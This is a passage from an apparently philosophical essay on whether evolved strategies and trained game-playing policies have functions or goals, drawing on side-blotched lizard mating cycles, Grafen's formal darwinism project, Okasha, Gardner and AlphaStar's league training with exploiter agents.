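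Attributing functions to strategies works less well when the population cycles. Male side-blotched lizards in California have three mating strategies that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, and the most common type keeps changing. Okasha denies that these strategies have functions, because at any time most of the lizards use one that isn't a best response. If a strategy had a function only while it was advantageous, functions would "keep popping into and out of existence" as the population cycled.

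The claim about most lizards holds for narrow cycles but not for wide ones. If 60% play rock, 6% paper and 34% scissors, rock earns 0.28, paper 0.26 and scissors −0.54, so most are playing the best response. But paper soon becomes the best response, so the worry about short-lived functions remains.

### An agenda without a guarantee

Alan Grafen has tried to justify treating organisms as maximising agents without claiming that populations climb towards a peak. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), he says that Lyapunov and gradient functions don't represent what biologists mean by fitness maximisation. His results instead link changes in gene frequencies to an optimisation problem that each organism faces.

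Birch points out that these links would hold equally well in a population that cycles forever. In each phase of a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the genes whose carriers are fitter at the time spread, but no improvement accumulates. The links therefore can't show that selection brings organisms closer to an optimum.

Gardner thinks critics who raise such objections expect the wrong thing from the theory. Biologists need it to identify the agent and its agenda, and a trait can have an optimum without being at it. Similarly, player 1's loss defines what counts as a gain for player 1 but doesn't guarantee one. This seems a fair defence of saying that a player has a goal while the joint process has none, but it doesn't support saying that training brings the player closer to that goal.

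Wilson reports that Okasha, in a 2018 book, finds it reasonable to treat the products of selection as agents but thinks that treating selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. A trained policy corresponds to a product of selection, and the joint training process corresponds to selection itself.

### Payoffs that somebody chose

The comparison with evolution has limits. A lizard keeps its mating strategy for life while the population around it changes, so it resembles a frozen policy more than a learner. More importantly, developers choose the rewards and opponents in a league, whereas nobody chose the lizards' payoffs. Developers can also change how the joint process behaves, for example by adding the penalty that makes the players in the xy game settle.

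An exploiter's purpose comes from its developers at DeepMind, who added exploiters to make the main agents harder to beat. An exploiter that beats the main agent with one simple attack and loses to every other opponent serves that purpose, and so does one whose win rate falls because the main agent has learned to stop the attack.

But the developers' purpose needn't become a goal of anything they train. The AlphaStar developers wanted agents that could handle every style of play. The agent they trained by plain self-play earned rewards only for beating its latest copy, and it forgot how to beat earlier ones.
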